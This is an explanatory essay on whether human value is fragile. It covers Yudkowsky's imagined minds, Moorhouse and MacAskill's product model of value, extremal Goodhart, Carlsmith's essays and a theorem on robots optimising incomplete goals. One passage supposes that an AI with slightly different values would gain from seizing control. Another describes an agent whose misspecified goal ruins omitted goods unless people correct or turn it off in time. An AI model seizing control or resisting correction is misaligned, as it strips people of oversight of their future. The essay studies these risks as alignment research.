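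Yudkowsky did not try to prove the premises in the essay. He wrote that a full defence would draw on about three quarters of his posts on the blog Overcoming Bias. He did answer at length the objection that the thesis is provincial, since a galaxy of strange beings pursuing goals we cannot understand could be just as good as one full of people like us. Yudkowsky replied that he would welcome such a galaxy, but he thinks the wish for a varied and surprising universe is itself a human value. A paperclip maximiser, an imaginary agent that wants only to make as many paperclips as possible, doesn't have it. Anyone who would welcome the strange beings but not the paperclips is already applying a standard, perhaps that the beings should be conscious and enjoy what they do. Moral realists may answer that other minds could discover the same standard by reflection, which would undermine the second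 premise.

### Three minds with one thing missing

The fourth premise rests on three imagined minds. The first lacks boredom, the human dislike of repetition, so it finds one superb experience and replays it everywhere it can reach until the end of time. Nobody in this future suffers, and each replay is as pleasant as the first. A hedonist would see nothing wrong with this future, since it is very close to a universe of hedonium. Someone who values variety will think nearly everything is lost only if they also think repetitions add almost nothing.

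The second mind wants the feelings that people enjoy but doesn't care whether they correspond to anything real. It feels that it has made a great discovery, found the perfect lover or helped a friend, though it has done none of these things. This resembles the philosopher Robert Nozick's "experience machine", a device that would give its user any experiences they liked. Many people say they would refuse to plug in, which suggests they care about more than how their lives feel. But someone could refuse the machine and still think a life inside it is worth half as much as a real one. Yudkowsky needs the stronger judgement that a universe of such lives is worth almost nothing.

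The third mind makes real discoveries but is not conscious, so nobody is there to enjoy them. Yudkowsky doesn't know whether such a mind is possible. If it is, hedonists will agree with him that its future is worthless, and so will many people who value knowledge or friendship, because these seem to be good only for someone who can experience them. This is the most convincing of the three cases, since consciousness seems to be a condition for the other goods to count at all rather than one good among many.

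People tolerate a great deal of repetition, which complicates the case about boredom. *In Praise of Boredom* (Yudkowsky, 2009) observes that nobody should want to get bored with breathing, or with changing their beliefs in response to evidence. Yudkowsky suggests that novelty matters at a level between these two, where an activity can teach us something we didn't already know, unlike replaying one level of a video game in slightly different colours.

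A dimension of value can be present but set to the wrong level, and the result may be nearly as bad as if it were absent. A mind could have a sense of boredom, for example, but get bored too rarely or too easily by our standards. Aliens who count a new shade of pixel as a new experience would, to us, be doing the same thing forever. Aliens who are more easily bored than we are might look at one day in one human life and see no reason to look at another.

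Some readers of *In Praise of Boredom* doubted that boredom is as widely shared a value as Yudkowsky supposed. One commenter pointed out that many people seem happy to keep winning in the same way year after year. Another replied that these people's lives probably do change from year to year, and that they would find true repetition unbearable. A third noted that some people love playing the same racing game thousands of times, and that others are happy with bowling. None of them had data, but the exchange suggests that people differ in how much novelty they need, so a future that one person finds intolerably dull might suit another.

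### Whether any capable mind would be curious

Another objection is that boredom and curiosity are not accidents of human evolution, because any agent pursuing goals in a complicated world needs to look for better methods and form accurate beliefs. If so, an agent that began with no interest in novelty or truth would develop both interests as means to its other goals, and the first two of Yudkowsky's minds would be unlikely to arise.

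Yudkowsky replies that exploring as a means eventually stops being worthwhile. *In Praise of Boredom* describes how the paperclip maximiser would first devote many resources to finding better ways to make paperclips. As the improvements became smaller, it would search less and produce more, until it just used the best known method over and over. People, by contrast, want a steady supply of new things for their own sake, even when they have nothing else to gain from them.

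Statisticians study a simple version of this problem, in which a gambler repeatedly chooses among slot machines with unknown payouts. Under the best strategies, the number of pulls spent on inferior machines grows only with the logarithm of the total number of pulls. A gambler who plays a billion times instead of a million needs only about one and a half times as much exploration. But if the machines keep changing, exploration never stops being useful. Rival civilisations or unexpected dangers might likewise give a real agent reason to keep exploring.

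Even where exploration is useful, an agent might explore without being curious. *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes human curiosity as a set of instincts about what is worth investigating. People are curious about a strange squawk from the bathroom, but not about seeing that their hand is still attached to their wrist. A different kind of mind could lack these instincts and instead learn general lessons from cases where curiosity was useful. Even a real drive to learn would not bring the other human goods with it. As *A mind needn't be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity* notes, keeping humans around is not the most efficient way to satisfy such a drive.

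These replies are fairly convincing about the very long run, but they don't fully answer the objection. An agent might spend ages solving problems harder than any that humans have solved. If it were conscious and enjoyed the work, that period could contain more of what we value than all of history so far, though still only a tiny fraction of what was possible. But the usefulness of curiosity doesn't settle whether the agent would be conscious.

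### Complexity and fragility

Value is complex if many different things matter, and fragile if losing one of them ruins the whole. Suppose five goods matter, say happiness, freedom, friendship, knowledge and variety, and we score each future from 0 to 1 on each good. The table compares two ways of combining the scores.

| Scores on the five goods | Average | Product |
|---|---|---|
| 1 on four, 0 on the fifth | 0.8 | 0 |
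| 0.9 on all five | 0.9 | 0.59 |
| 0.5 on all five | 0.5 | 0.03 |

Both views are equally complex, but only the second is fragile. A future that lacks friendship loses a fifth of its value on the first view, which amounts to a sum with equal weights, and all of its value on the second, which multiplies the scores. The product is also low when all five goods are mediocre, since five scores of 0.5 give a value of only 1/32.

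A view can be fragile without being very complex. Yudkowsky's *In Praise of Boredom* names sympathy, boredom and consciousness as the most important human qualities, and says that losing any one of them would lose most of the future's expected value. But it adds that we might want to be friends with an alien species that had evolved just these few. This is more hopeful than the thesis of *Value is Fragile*, because on this view a civilisation might do quite well without inheriting the rest of human morality.

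Strong optimisation can lead to very bad outcomes even when value is a sum of goods rather than a product. A powerful agent that ignores one good may sacrifice it completely to gain a little more of the others, and some goods can fall far below zero. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) build on a model by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, who had found conditions under which leaving one attribute out of an agent's goal always ends in catastrophe. They show that an agent can also produce a very bad outcome when it cares about every attribute but trades them off at the wrong rates, though their result doesn't establish how likely such goals are.

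Yudkowsky's three minds are supposed to produce futures worth nothing or almost nothing, whereas multiplying several middling scores gives a low but positive value.

### A model of value as a product

Moorhouse and MacAskill turn the idea of fragility into a toy model. The value of the future is the product of *n* factors,

*V* = *s*₁ × *s*₂ × … × *s*ₙ,

where each factor is independent of the others and equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. The average score on each factor is one half, so the mean of *V* is (1/2)ⁿ. With five factors it is 1/32, or about 0.03.

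When scores are multiplied, one low score can make the product small even if the average is high. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87, which have an average of 0.78 but a product of 0.021. Replacing the 0.03 with 0.9 would raise the product to 0.64.

The model has an exact solution. The chance that *V* exceeds some value *x* is

1 − *x* × (1 + *t* + *t*²/2! + … + *t*ⁿ⁻¹/(*n* − 1)!), where *t* = −ln *x*.

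With five factors, this confirms Moorhouse and MacAskill's figures. A future at the 75th percentile has a value of about 0.034, and one at the 99.9th has a value of about 0.48. Only about 1.5% of futures have more than half the value of the one at the 99.9th percentile.

Their definition of a best feasible future, however, uses the 99.99th percentile, which in this model is 0.64. A mostly-great future then needs more than 0.32, and only 0.6% of futures exceed that. They suggest calling a view fussy if it counts fewer than about 1% of futures as mostly great, so the choice of percentile slightly affects the label. The table uses the 99.99th percentile throughout.

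| Number of factors | Mean value | Best feasible future | Share of futures that are mostly great |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 50% |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.99 | 16% |
| 3 | 0.125 | 0.92 | 4.4% |
| 5 | 0.031 | 0.64 | 0.6% |
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.11 | 0.08% |

With five factors, a civilisation that scores 0.8 on each only just qualifies as mostly great, because 0.8⁵ is 0.33. If it scores 0.7 on each, it achieves about a quarter of the value of the best feasible future. With ten factors, even the best feasible future is far from perfect.

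### Where a civilisation might go wrong

The factors stand for questions that a rich and peaceful civilisation might answer badly. One is how many people there should be. On the total view, the best future may contain a vast number of beings who are each only moderately well off, in which case a small population of extremely happy people would miss almost all the value. The reverse may hold on critical-level views, or on variable-value views, which combine total and average wellbeing. Another question is how long lives should be. If living longer adds less and less to a person's lifetime wellbeing, then on the total view it is wasteful to use resources on a few enormously long lives when they could have supported many shorter ones.

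Digital minds raise a similar problem. Moorhouse and MacAskill see no policy towards them that is safe on every reasonable view. If people own digital minds and treat them like ordinary software, those minds may be far worse off than they could have been, even if they never suffer. If death is bad in itself, shutting them down could be an enormous catastrophe. But if digital minds get full voting rights and multiply quickly, they will soon outvote everyone else. Someone who thinks that human values have special importance might see that as losing nearly everything worthwhile.

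A civilisation could also choose the wrong account of wellbeing, as in the case of the happiness machines, or neglect diversity and fill space with near-copies of one life. Moorhouse and MacAskill list many other possible errors:

- People might tolerate some suffering for the sake of autonomy, when suffering deserves far more weight.
- A liberal society might ban the most valuable experiences as unnatural, much as most countries ban recreational drugs.
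- Whoever arrives first might claim the stars. If everyone received an equal share instead, many owners might waste theirs.
- Some groups might live short natural lives beside others with extraordinarily long and wonderful ones, when inequality is bad in itself.
- The first generation able to fix its values permanently might do so before it had reflected on them.
- Later generations might make mistakes about infinite value, about whether we live in a simulation, or about acausal trade, which is cooperation between civilisations that never communicate.

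Another possible error is to care less about later years merely because they are later. In a note, MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine a choice that improves one year by some amount but makes every year from 2250 worse by half that amount, for almost a million years. They say that someone who discounts by 2% a year from 2100 would accept this trade. In fact, the discounted losses slightly exceed the gain. If the losses began in 2300 instead, they would come to less than half the gain after discounting, and that person would accept. Without discounting, the losses are about half a million times the gain.

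Moorhouse and MacAskill argue from history that such errors are easy to make. Since the invention of farming, most people have lived in societies with slavery, the subjugation of women or savage punishments, and even the victims often did not see that these were wrong. Tens of billions of farmed animals now live in misery every year. People with many different moral views also condemn the present. Opponents of abortion count over 70 million deaths a year, cosmopolitans point to children who die of easily preventable diseases, and socialists to extreme inequality.

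This is good evidence that societies make serious moral mistakes without noticing, but weaker evidence for the product model. These views contradict one another, so they cannot all be right about what the catastrophe is. Moorhouse and MacAskill claim only that, on each view, the present world loses a significant fraction of its potential value, which could also be true if value were a sum of goods.

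The list also includes errors that matter on some moral views but not on others. If hedonism is true, a lack of diversity does not in itself reduce value, so it is not a factor. Multiplying over the whole list would therefore count too many factors for any particular view.

Even a wealthy, well-informed society might not notice what was missing and put it right. People get used to their circumstances, and future people may be able to engineer their own preferences so that they are content with a mediocre world. Some losses also leave nobody to complain. For example, if a future has far too few people, those who do exist may have everything they want.

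### What the scores assume

The model's pessimistic result depends on its assumption that a civilisation is as likely to score 0.1 on a factor as 0.9. If each score were instead spread evenly between 0.8 and 1, the mean value of a future with five factors would be 0.59, and no future could fall below 0.33. The form of the value function therefore makes great futures rare only if large errors are also common, which the model assumes without giving evidence.

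Another difficulty is that the mean depends on how many factors are counted. If someone splits wellbeing into pleasure and friendship and still treats every score as uniform, five factors become six and the mean halves, although the world hasn't changed. To avoid this, the two new scores would have to be higher on average, so that their product had the same distribution as the original score.

Fragile views can also differ in how much value is lost when several things are mediocre. Suppose value is the geometric mean of the five scores (the fifth root of their product). A zero on any factor still reduces the total to zero, so the view is fragile in Yudkowsky's sense. But five scores of 0.5 give 0.5 instead of 0.03, and about 35% of futures are mostly great instead of 0.6%.

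The product and the geometric mean rank gambles differently. Compare a certain future that scores 0.5 on everything with a gamble that has a one-in-ten chance of a perfect future and otherwise leads to extinction. Someone who accepts the product should prefer the gamble, while someone who accepts the geometric mean should prefer the certain future. Probably more people would choose the certain future. Yudkowsky's cases concern goods that are missing altogether, so they give no reason to choose one view over the other.

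Moorhouse and MacAskill offer an analogy with individual lives. Someone with good health, work and relationships but severe depression might have a level of wellbeing closer to that of an average person than to that of the happiest people. This shows that goods in a life are not perfect substitutes. But the average life is still well worth living, so the analogy supports a large loss of value rather than a near-total one. They also suggest that wealth behaves roughly like a product of several advantages, but this concerns how people become rich, not how valuable their lives are.

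### When the factors move together

The assumption of independence is also doubtful. A civilisation with honest debate and wise institutions would probably do better than average on most of the questions, while a cruel dictatorship might get nearly all of them wrong.

MacAskill (2025), in *How to Make the Future Better*, works out the extreme case in which all the factors have the same score. With five factors, the mean rises from 1/32 to 1/6 and the median from about 0.009 to 0.031, although the average score on each factor is still one half. About 13% of futures are then mostly great, roughly twenty times the share under independence.

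MacAskill notes the uncomfortable implication that a single decision-maker might produce a better future in expectation than many separate ones, even if that person did somewhat worse on each question, because the chance of getting everything right would be higher. He finds the argument intriguing but urges caution because centralised power has a terrible record.

Some factors may instead work against each other. A larger population may leave less for each person, and more freedom may mean less safety. Suppose two factors have scores that always add up to 1, so any gain on one is matched by an equal loss on the other. The mean product is then 1/6, compared with 1/4 if the factors were independent. But the best possible product is only 1/4, which a civilisation reaches by scoring 0.5 on both. About 71% of futures achieve more than half of that. Tradeoffs therefore make the future worse in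 absolute terms but bring more futures close to the best feasible one.

### Futures worse than nothing

Every score in the model lies between 0 and 1, so the product is never negative, and the worst future the model can represent is barely better than extinction. But several of the listed errors could produce much worse futures, such as one where a civilisation creates vast numbers of suffering digital minds. In the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* (2026), Moorhouse explains that he and MacAskill left such futures out to keep their argument focused. He does not think they are very unlikely or that people should ignore them.

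The model can't include futures with negative value just by letting each factor run from −1 to 1, because two terrible scores would multiply to give a good future. It would make more sense to separate the factors that determine whether life is good or bad on balance from those that amplify the result, such as the number of minds and how long they last. A large score on an amplifying factor would then make a good future better and a bad one worse. In the original model, a higher score on any factor is always an improvement, so that model is a poor guide to priorities when the future might be negative.

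## How strong optimisation drives similar values apart

Two moral views can endorse most of the same goods and still recommend very different futures. Each of Yudkowsky's imagined minds lacked something entirely, such as boredom or consciousness. A smaller disagreement about what makes a life good or how much each good matters can have similar results if whoever acts on one of the views has enough power.

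Hedonists and objective-list theorists both favour health and wealth today, but mostly as means to different ends. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) argues that such agreement will probably break down once a society has plenty of both.

A simple calculation shows how quickly the agreement can fade. The first 10 units of a civilisation's resources go to health, and each adds 10 points on both views. After that nobody is ill, and each further unit adds 1 point of bliss for the hedonist or 1 point of friendship and knowledge for the list theorist. If neither gives any credit for the other's choice, a future planned by the hedonist looks like this to the list theorist:

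| Units of resources | Points from the list theorist's own plan | Points from the hedonist's plan | Share achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 100 | 100% |
| 110 | 200 | 100 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 1,090 | 100 | 9% |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000,090 | 100 | 0.01% |

Both people value the same things as before, but health, on which they agree, is now a tiny part of what they could achieve. Most objective lists also include pleasure, however, and if the list theorist gave half a point for each unit of bliss, the share would never fall below 50%. The two ideals have almost nothing in common only if the list theorist thinks bliss is worth very little without the other goods.

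In *An even deeper atheism* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith quotes the blogger Scott Alexander's comparison of moral theories to train lines in the San Francisco Bay Area. Between Balboa Park and West Oakland, it doesn't matter which line you take. Further on, the red line goes to Richmond and the green line to Warm Springs, on opposite sides of the map. Moral theories agree about theft and charity because people built them to fit such familiar cases, but these cases give little guidance on what to do with a galaxy.

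### Extremal Goodhart

According to Goodhart's law, a measure stops being reliable once people make it their target. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes several ways this can happen. In regressional Goodhart, the measure is imperfectly correlated with the goal. A basketball coach who picks tall players will find that some play worse than their height suggested, but height is still a useful guide. In extremal Goodhart, strong optimisation leads to cases so unusual that the correlation no longer holds. A coach who looked for the tallest person on record would pick Robert Wadlow, who was 2.72 metres tall and needed leg braces to walk.

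This applies to ethics if we treat an agent's slightly wrong values as the measure and the right values as the goal. The two may agree closely about the options people face today. But a powerful agent searches a far larger range of options, and Carlsmith describes the worry that, within this range, an option's scoring highest by the wrong values is no evidence that it scores well by the right ones. If so, we should expect the future the agent chooses to be about as good as a random arrangement of matter and energy, which is presumably worth almost nothing.

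The effect appears in a hypothetical search where an agent picks the candidate future it scores highest. Half of the candidates are worth 1 and half are worth 0. The agent's scores are correct, except that a flaw in its values gives one candidate in a million a random bonus of up to 10,000 points. If the agent chooses from ten candidates, its pick is worth 1 about 99.9% of the time. Among a hundred million candidates, about a hundred have the bonus, and the one with the largest bonus wins. That candidate is worth 1 only about half the time, the same as one picked at random.

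Carlsmith does not consider the argument airtight, because it needs an account of when and why the correlation breaks down. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, supply part of one. They write the measure as

*M* = *G* + *ξ*,

where *G* is the true goal and *ξ* is an error independent of it. If both follow bell curves, the correlation between *M* and *G* among the top-scoring options does fade, but extremely slowly. If the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, *M* and *G* become negatively correlated among the top scores, and further optimisation does harm. In an intermediate case, which they call weak Goodhart, it is merely useless.

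They also give a rough rule for how selective one can safely be when errors have thick tails. With a correlation of 0.9 between measure and goal, one should not select more narrowly than the top 49% of options. With a correlation of 0.99, the limit is the top 14%. Selecting the top 1% requires a correlation of about 0.99995. An agent choosing one future out of billions would be far more selective than that.

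The result also gives some reason for hope, because if true value has a thicker tail than the error, the highest scores mostly go to excellent options. The heavy-tailed distribution of value that makes the best futures so much better than the rest could therefore also make them easier to identify, provided the agent's values track true value at all. Much also depends on whether the errors are independent of the goal. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) gives an example in which large errors tend to occur where the goal is low, so maximising the measure minimises the goal. Nobody knows which of these cases best describes the gap between two moral views.

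In some problems, a small error in the reward can stop an agent from ever pursuing its intended goal. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an agent that gets a large reward *M* for reaching a goal, but then spends a very long time in an ordinary state before it can try again. A flawed version of the reward also gives the agent *M*/20 for each step it spends at a stepping stone on the way. If *M* is 100 and each round trip takes 1,000 steps, pursuing the goal earns an average of about 0.1 per step, while waiting at the stepping stone earns 5, so the agent waits there forever. A civilisation that valued wealth slightly for its own sake might similarly keep saving and never spend anything on good lives.

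### Fragility and reflection

Carlsmith distinguishes two claims that people often conflate, and adds a third that follows from them. All three concern "values on reflection", the consistent set of values someone would endorse after thinking their commitments through.

- *Value fragility*: if two agents have slightly different values on reflection, a future that one of them optimises very intensely will by default be worth little to the other.
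- *Extremely non-convergent reflection*: if two agents start with slightly different preferences, desires and ethical convictions, their values on reflection will differ at least somewhat.
- *Real-world divergence*: if two agents start with slightly different preferences, desires and ethical convictions, a future that one of them optimises very intensely for its values on reflection will by default be worth little to the other.

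Either of the first two claims could be true without the other. People might all reach the same values on reflection, even though any slight departure from those values would be disastrous. Or they might reach different values and still be fairly happy with one another's ideal futures.

Forethought uses an analogy to show how reflection could pull people apart. Two people who leave the same spot and walk 10 metres must still be close together, but they could be far apart after 100 miles. If their directions differ by 5 degrees, they are less than a metre apart after 10 metres and almost 9 miles apart after 100 miles. The analogy assumes that nothing draws them back together, such as an objective moral truth that careful thinkers tend to find.

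### Fragility between people

Both agents in these definitions could be human. *An even deeper atheism* asks whether, if value is fragile, most people are "paperclippers" relative to each other. Yudkowsky treated a future of repeated bliss as a catastrophe, yet some of Carlsmith's friends endorse such a future. Classical utilitarians and negative utilitarians, who care only about reducing suffering, often think in similar ways and belong to the same communities. But with unlimited power, classical utilitarians would fill the universe with bliss, while negative utilitarians might prefer it empty.

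Even hedonists could split into supporters of "hedonium-1" and "hedonium-2", each with a slightly different idea of the best pleasure. Forethought points out that two classical utilitarians would still have to agree on which physical structures produce pleasure most efficiently and which experiences are best. How much value each side loses if the other's hedonium is produced depends on how it rates that hedonium. The loss is 5% if it considers the rival hedonium 95% as good as its own, and nearly everything if it considers it a millionth as good. Extremal Goodhart explains how the larger loss could happen, but doesn't show that it is more likely.

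Taken to its extreme, the argument would lead each person to distrust everyone else, and even their own future self, whose values might change after reading a book or falling in love. Carlsmith does not accept this conclusion. He expects a great many people, given such power, would create something much better than paperclips. He presents it as something the premises imply unless another consideration blocks it, such as evidence that people's values converge.

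If a slight difference in our values makes my ideal future nearly worthless to you, the same reasoning applies to how I would value yours, but the losses need not be equal. Someone who values both pleasure and variety might think a universe of identical blissful minds worth almost nothing. A pure hedonist looking at a universe of varied blissful minds would regret only the pleasure given up for variety, which might be a small part of the total.

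The same holds between people and AI systems. Most writing on fragility is about how humans would judge a future that an AI controlled. Carlsmith adds that an AI with slightly different values might be just as dismayed by a future that humans had optimised. It would then have more to gain from seizing control, and so more reason to take the risk, than an AI that expected to be reasonably satisfied with a human-run world.

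### Whether the optimisation must be extreme

Human values and paperclips have so little in common that even a weak paperclip maximiser would produce almost nothing people want. Similar views, such as total and average utilitarianism, diverge less easily. Both favour curing diseases, and they disagree dramatically only when someone can decide how many people will exist. Fragility between similar views therefore seems to depend on an agent that can search a very wide range of options and has the resources to carry out the one it ranks highest.

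Some researchers have looked for ways to make a powerful agent optimise less hard. In the search described above, the agent could choose at random from the top-scoring 1% of the hundred million candidates instead of taking the winner. Only about a hundred of that million would have the bonus, and half of these would be truly good, so the chance of a worthless result would fall from about one half to 1 in 20,000.

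Mild optimisation is a good way to avoid disasters, but on linear views with heavy tails it may be a poor way to reach a mostly-great future. If the best uses of resources are extremely rare and vastly better than the rest, a random choice from the top 1% will almost certainly miss them. Even a cautious agent with exactly the right values would then miss out on most of the value it could have achieved.

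### Whether many agents would help

Spreading power among many agents does not by itself produce anything valuable, though people often find fragility less worrying when power is shared. Carlsmith imagines a universe divided among agents that want to maximise staples, thumbtacks and other office supplies. The variety would do little to reassure someone who wants none of these things.

Suppose the universe is divided equally among a thousand agents, and one of them has exactly the same values as a person whose values are linear. If the other agents produce nothing this person values, the person gets 0.1% of the achievable value. Giving everything to an agent chosen at random would have the same expected value but more risk. If the other 999 agents' shares were instead each worth 10% of the ideal, the total would be about 10%. The result depends more on how much the agents' goals overlap than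 on how many agents there are.

Competition could help if it changed what the agents do with their shares. Rivals might keep one another from pushing their goals to extremes, though an agent with limited resources can still devote them all to a single goal. The agents might also form institutions or ways of life that none of them planned but that outsiders would value. Carlsmith takes this idea seriously but has not found a convincing account of how it would work. A clearer remedy is for some agents to care about what others want, so that their success also serves people with different values. Trade could have a similar effect even if the agents didn't care about one another, provided each side had something to offer.

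A commenter on *An even deeper atheism* objected that this kind of reasoning would make ordinary population growth look bad. New people have slightly different values, and each reduces everyone else's share of power, but few would prefer an Earth with 800 million people to one with 8 billion for that reason. This is a good objection to the claim that any powerful being with different values makes one worse off, but it is less effective against the claim that value is fragile, because newcomers today work, trade and obey laws, and none of them can rearrange a galaxy. As Carlsmith notes, much of human coexistence depends on such limits. People therefore rarely learn what their neighbours would do with absolute power.

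### A theorem about incomplete goals

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) prove a precise version of the idea that strongly optimising an incomplete goal does harm. In their model, a person cares about *L* attributes of the world but gives a robot a goal that mentions only *J* of them, where *J* < *L*. More of each attribute is always better, but resources are limited, so beyond some point the robot can raise one attribute only by lowering another. The goal never changes, and the robot pursues it as far as possible.

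If the world settles into a final state, every attribute missing from the robot's goal ends up at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it a little more and use the freed resources for something the goal includes. This isn't necessarily terrible, because the minimum might be tolerable.

The main theorem gives conditions under which the outcome is certain to be terrible. Pushing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. (Formally, the set of feasible states with utility of at least *u* is compact for every *u*.) At least one omitted attribute must also be able to fall low enough. For any level of utility, however bad, the robot will bring utility to that level or below if the attribute's minimum possible value is low enough.

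In one example, the designers of a website that recommends content care equally about advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity and community wellbeing. The squares of the four scores can add up to at most 100, so the best possible outcome is 5 on each, a total of 20. Suppose the site starts with 1 on revenue and engagement and 7 on diversity and wellbeing, a total of 16. A robot that maximises only revenue and engagement could improve the site at first, and might even pass through the best outcome. But it would continue until revenue and engagement were each about 7.1 and the other two were 0, a total of about 14.1.

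The loss is small here because negative scores would also use up the budget, whereas the theorem assumes that lowering an attribute always frees resources. A simpler case with two goods satisfies that assumption. The scores for happiness and friendship can add up to at most 10, and a score of *s* contributes 1 − e⁻ˢ to total value. Each extra point is worth less than the one before, and total value falls increasingly fast as a score drops below zero, which might stand for hatred or betrayal. A robot that cares only about happiness chooses outcomes further down the table.

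| Happiness | Friendship | Total value |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 1.99 |
| 10 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 12 | −2 | −5.4 |
| 15 | −5 | −146 |

The catastrophe comes from diminishing returns combined with a very low floor. If friendship could not fall below 0, the robot would stop at a total value of 1.00, about half of the best. If every point of either good contributed the same amount, the total would be identical in every row, so leaving out friendship would do no harm.

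Many goods in the far future have a natural minimum of zero. A galaxy of identical blissful minds may contain no friendship, but it need not contain any betrayal, so the theorem does not predict disaster here. Concluding that this galaxy is nearly worthless requires something like the product model, in which a zero on one good makes the total value zero.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show two ways to avoid this result. If the robot must leave every omitted attribute unchanged, any progress on a suitably chosen goal is a real improvement. The person can also keep revising the goal to cover whatever matters most at the moment, which guarantees progress for a while if the robot wastes nothing and changes the world slowly enough. If the robot can be wasteful, it might ruin an omitted attribute for a trivial gain, so the person's safest choice is to turn it off at once. The danger therefore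 depends both on how wrong the goal is and on how long an agent pursues it before anyone can correct it.

### Grace's objection

Carlsmith notes an objection from the researcher Katja Grace that Yudkowsky's examples are rather specific ways of being slightly wrong. Grace argued in 2019 that forgetting to value consciousness is like forgetting the nostrils when describing a face. A person might do that, but a machine that had learned from many faces would probably make subtler mistakes and usually produce something quite face-like. If machines learn human values from examples, their errors might likewise be much less destructive than leaving out something valuable altogether.

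Grace also doubted that one flawed agent would suddenly take over the world. If AI systems gain influence gradually, people can keep modifying them, and the outcome depends on whether people correct them as fast as their influence grows. Governments, companies and individuals already pursue goals that differ from what most people want, and laws and social pressure restrain them. Even if some error became permanent, the result might still be a utopia, though not the best one imaginable.

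Critics replied that "slightly wrong" has no fixed meaning. Two ideas of a good life may seem almost identical to a person but be far apart in a machine's representation, or the reverse. Image recognition shows how strong optimisation can expose flaws in a network that does well on ordinary photographs. When researchers adjust a picture to make part of the network respond as strongly as possible, with no other constraints, the result is often visual noise. Defenders of Grace's view could answer that better training data would improve the machine's concepts, and that a machine could be a helpful assistant without maximising any fixed account of human values.

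The disagreement is about which errors are likely and what happens after them, so neither side can settle it by examining human values alone. Grace's case against sudden disaster is plausible if people can still correct mistakes. Her suggestion about the wondrous utopia is less reassuring on fussy views, because common-sense utopia is wondrous too and the hedonistic utilitarian still gives it a value of 0.0001 or less.

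### What language models know about human values

Language models have made part of Grace's argument much easier to test. In the forum discussion *Fragility of Value vs LLMs*, one participant argued that a model's answers to moral dilemmas would be messy in roughly the same way as human answers, and that the original thesis now seemed a little absurd. Another replied that understanding a value is different from having it; a good con artist, for example, understands what a victim cares about without caring about it too.

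There is strong evidence that language models can understand human values. In *How Well Can a Large Language Model Infer the Value Representations Expressed* (2026), one copy of a model described a value at work in a particular kind of relationship, such as one based on authority or on equal exchange, and another copy had to name the value. Gemini, GPT, Llama and Mistral models all recognised the values at high rates. This is evidence against any version of the fragility argument in which machines fail because human values are too complicated for them to learn.

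Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026), in *Value Entanglement*, examined whether models keep moral, grammatical and economic goodness apart, as people do. They looked at the models' behaviour and internal activity, and found that some models frequently confuse the three. This confusion might rarely matter in conversation, but it could matter a great deal if a powerful agent optimised for a concept of goodness that included a little grammatical correctness.

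Whether models act on the values they recognise is a separate question. *BACH-V* (Zhang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three abilities: interpreting an abstract value, recognising it in concrete events, and applying it to decisions. *VAL-Bench* (Gupta, O'Shea and Barez, 2025) notes that most existing tests check whether a model refuses certain requests or breaks set rules, which does not show whether it upholds coherent values on controversial questions.

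Good behaviour in tests would be encouraging, but it could not rule out extremal Goodhart. *Embedded Agency* explains that a flawed measure may show no sign of failure under weak optimisation and then fail sharply under strong optimisation. Today's tests use questions and tasks that people can understand and check, and none of them covers what a model would do if it controlled a galaxy.

*How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, a later essay by Carlsmith, argues that safety may not require passing such a test, because people do not have to build systems with long-term goals that they would be happy to see pursued to the extreme. Image classifiers process pictures differently from human vision, and adversaries can fool them with images that would not fool a person, yet they can be reliable enough to be useful. Systems with strange motives might be safe in the same way, especially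 at intermediate levels of ability.

That would help to prevent catastrophes, but someone would still have to decide how to use the resources of the affectable universe. Hedonists and objective-list theorists disagree about this, and a model that represented human values perfectly would represent that disagreement too.

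## Which moral views put most futures far below the best

How demanding people's moral views are affects how much it matters whose ideal guides the future. Moorhouse and MacAskill examine the main kinds of value function to see which are fussy and which are easygoing. They apply their 1% threshold for fussiness to the futures that are likely if humanity survives but people try no harder than they do today to bring about whatever is best.

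On a fussy view, few possible futures are close to the best, but a civilisation that aims carefully for one of them can reach it. MacAskill made this point in the comments on *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* (MacAskill and finm, 2025), a forum summary of the argument. Someone with a fussy view can still expect a great future because they expect later generations to work towards it.

### Views without a ceiling

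A view is unbounded if it sets no limit, even in principle, on how good a world could be. The simplest unbounded views are linear. Suppose a civilisation uses a share *s* of the resources that a best feasible future would use, and gets a fraction *e* of the value that the best future would get from each unit. On a linear view, the value of its future is *s* × *e*. If it uses 90% of the resources half as well as possible, its future scores 0.45 and narrowly misses being mostly great.

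Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that linear views are fussy, because almost all accessible resources would have to go to a very specific use. A little over half can be enough, though, since using 60% of the resources at 90% efficiency gives a value of 0.54. Efficiency is the harder condition to meet, but only if value per unit of resources has a heavy tail. If it doesn't, a civilisation that settled most of the affectable universe could be mostly great without aiming at anything unusual.

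A utilitarian might also face diminishing returns in practice. Moorhouse and MacAskill mention three goals that could have this effect: producing infinite value, trading acausally with distant civilisations, and bargaining with beings who are simulating us. A civilisation would start with the most promising attempts, so further resources would achieve less and less. But these goals are so peculiar that a civilisation would still have to aim at something very specific to do well by them.

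Value could also grow faster or slower than resources. If it grew with the square of resources, a civilisation that used half of them perfectly would achieve only a quarter of the possible value. Moorhouse and MacAskill find such views very implausible, partly because someone who held one might accept a high risk of extinction for a chance to settle space slightly sooner.

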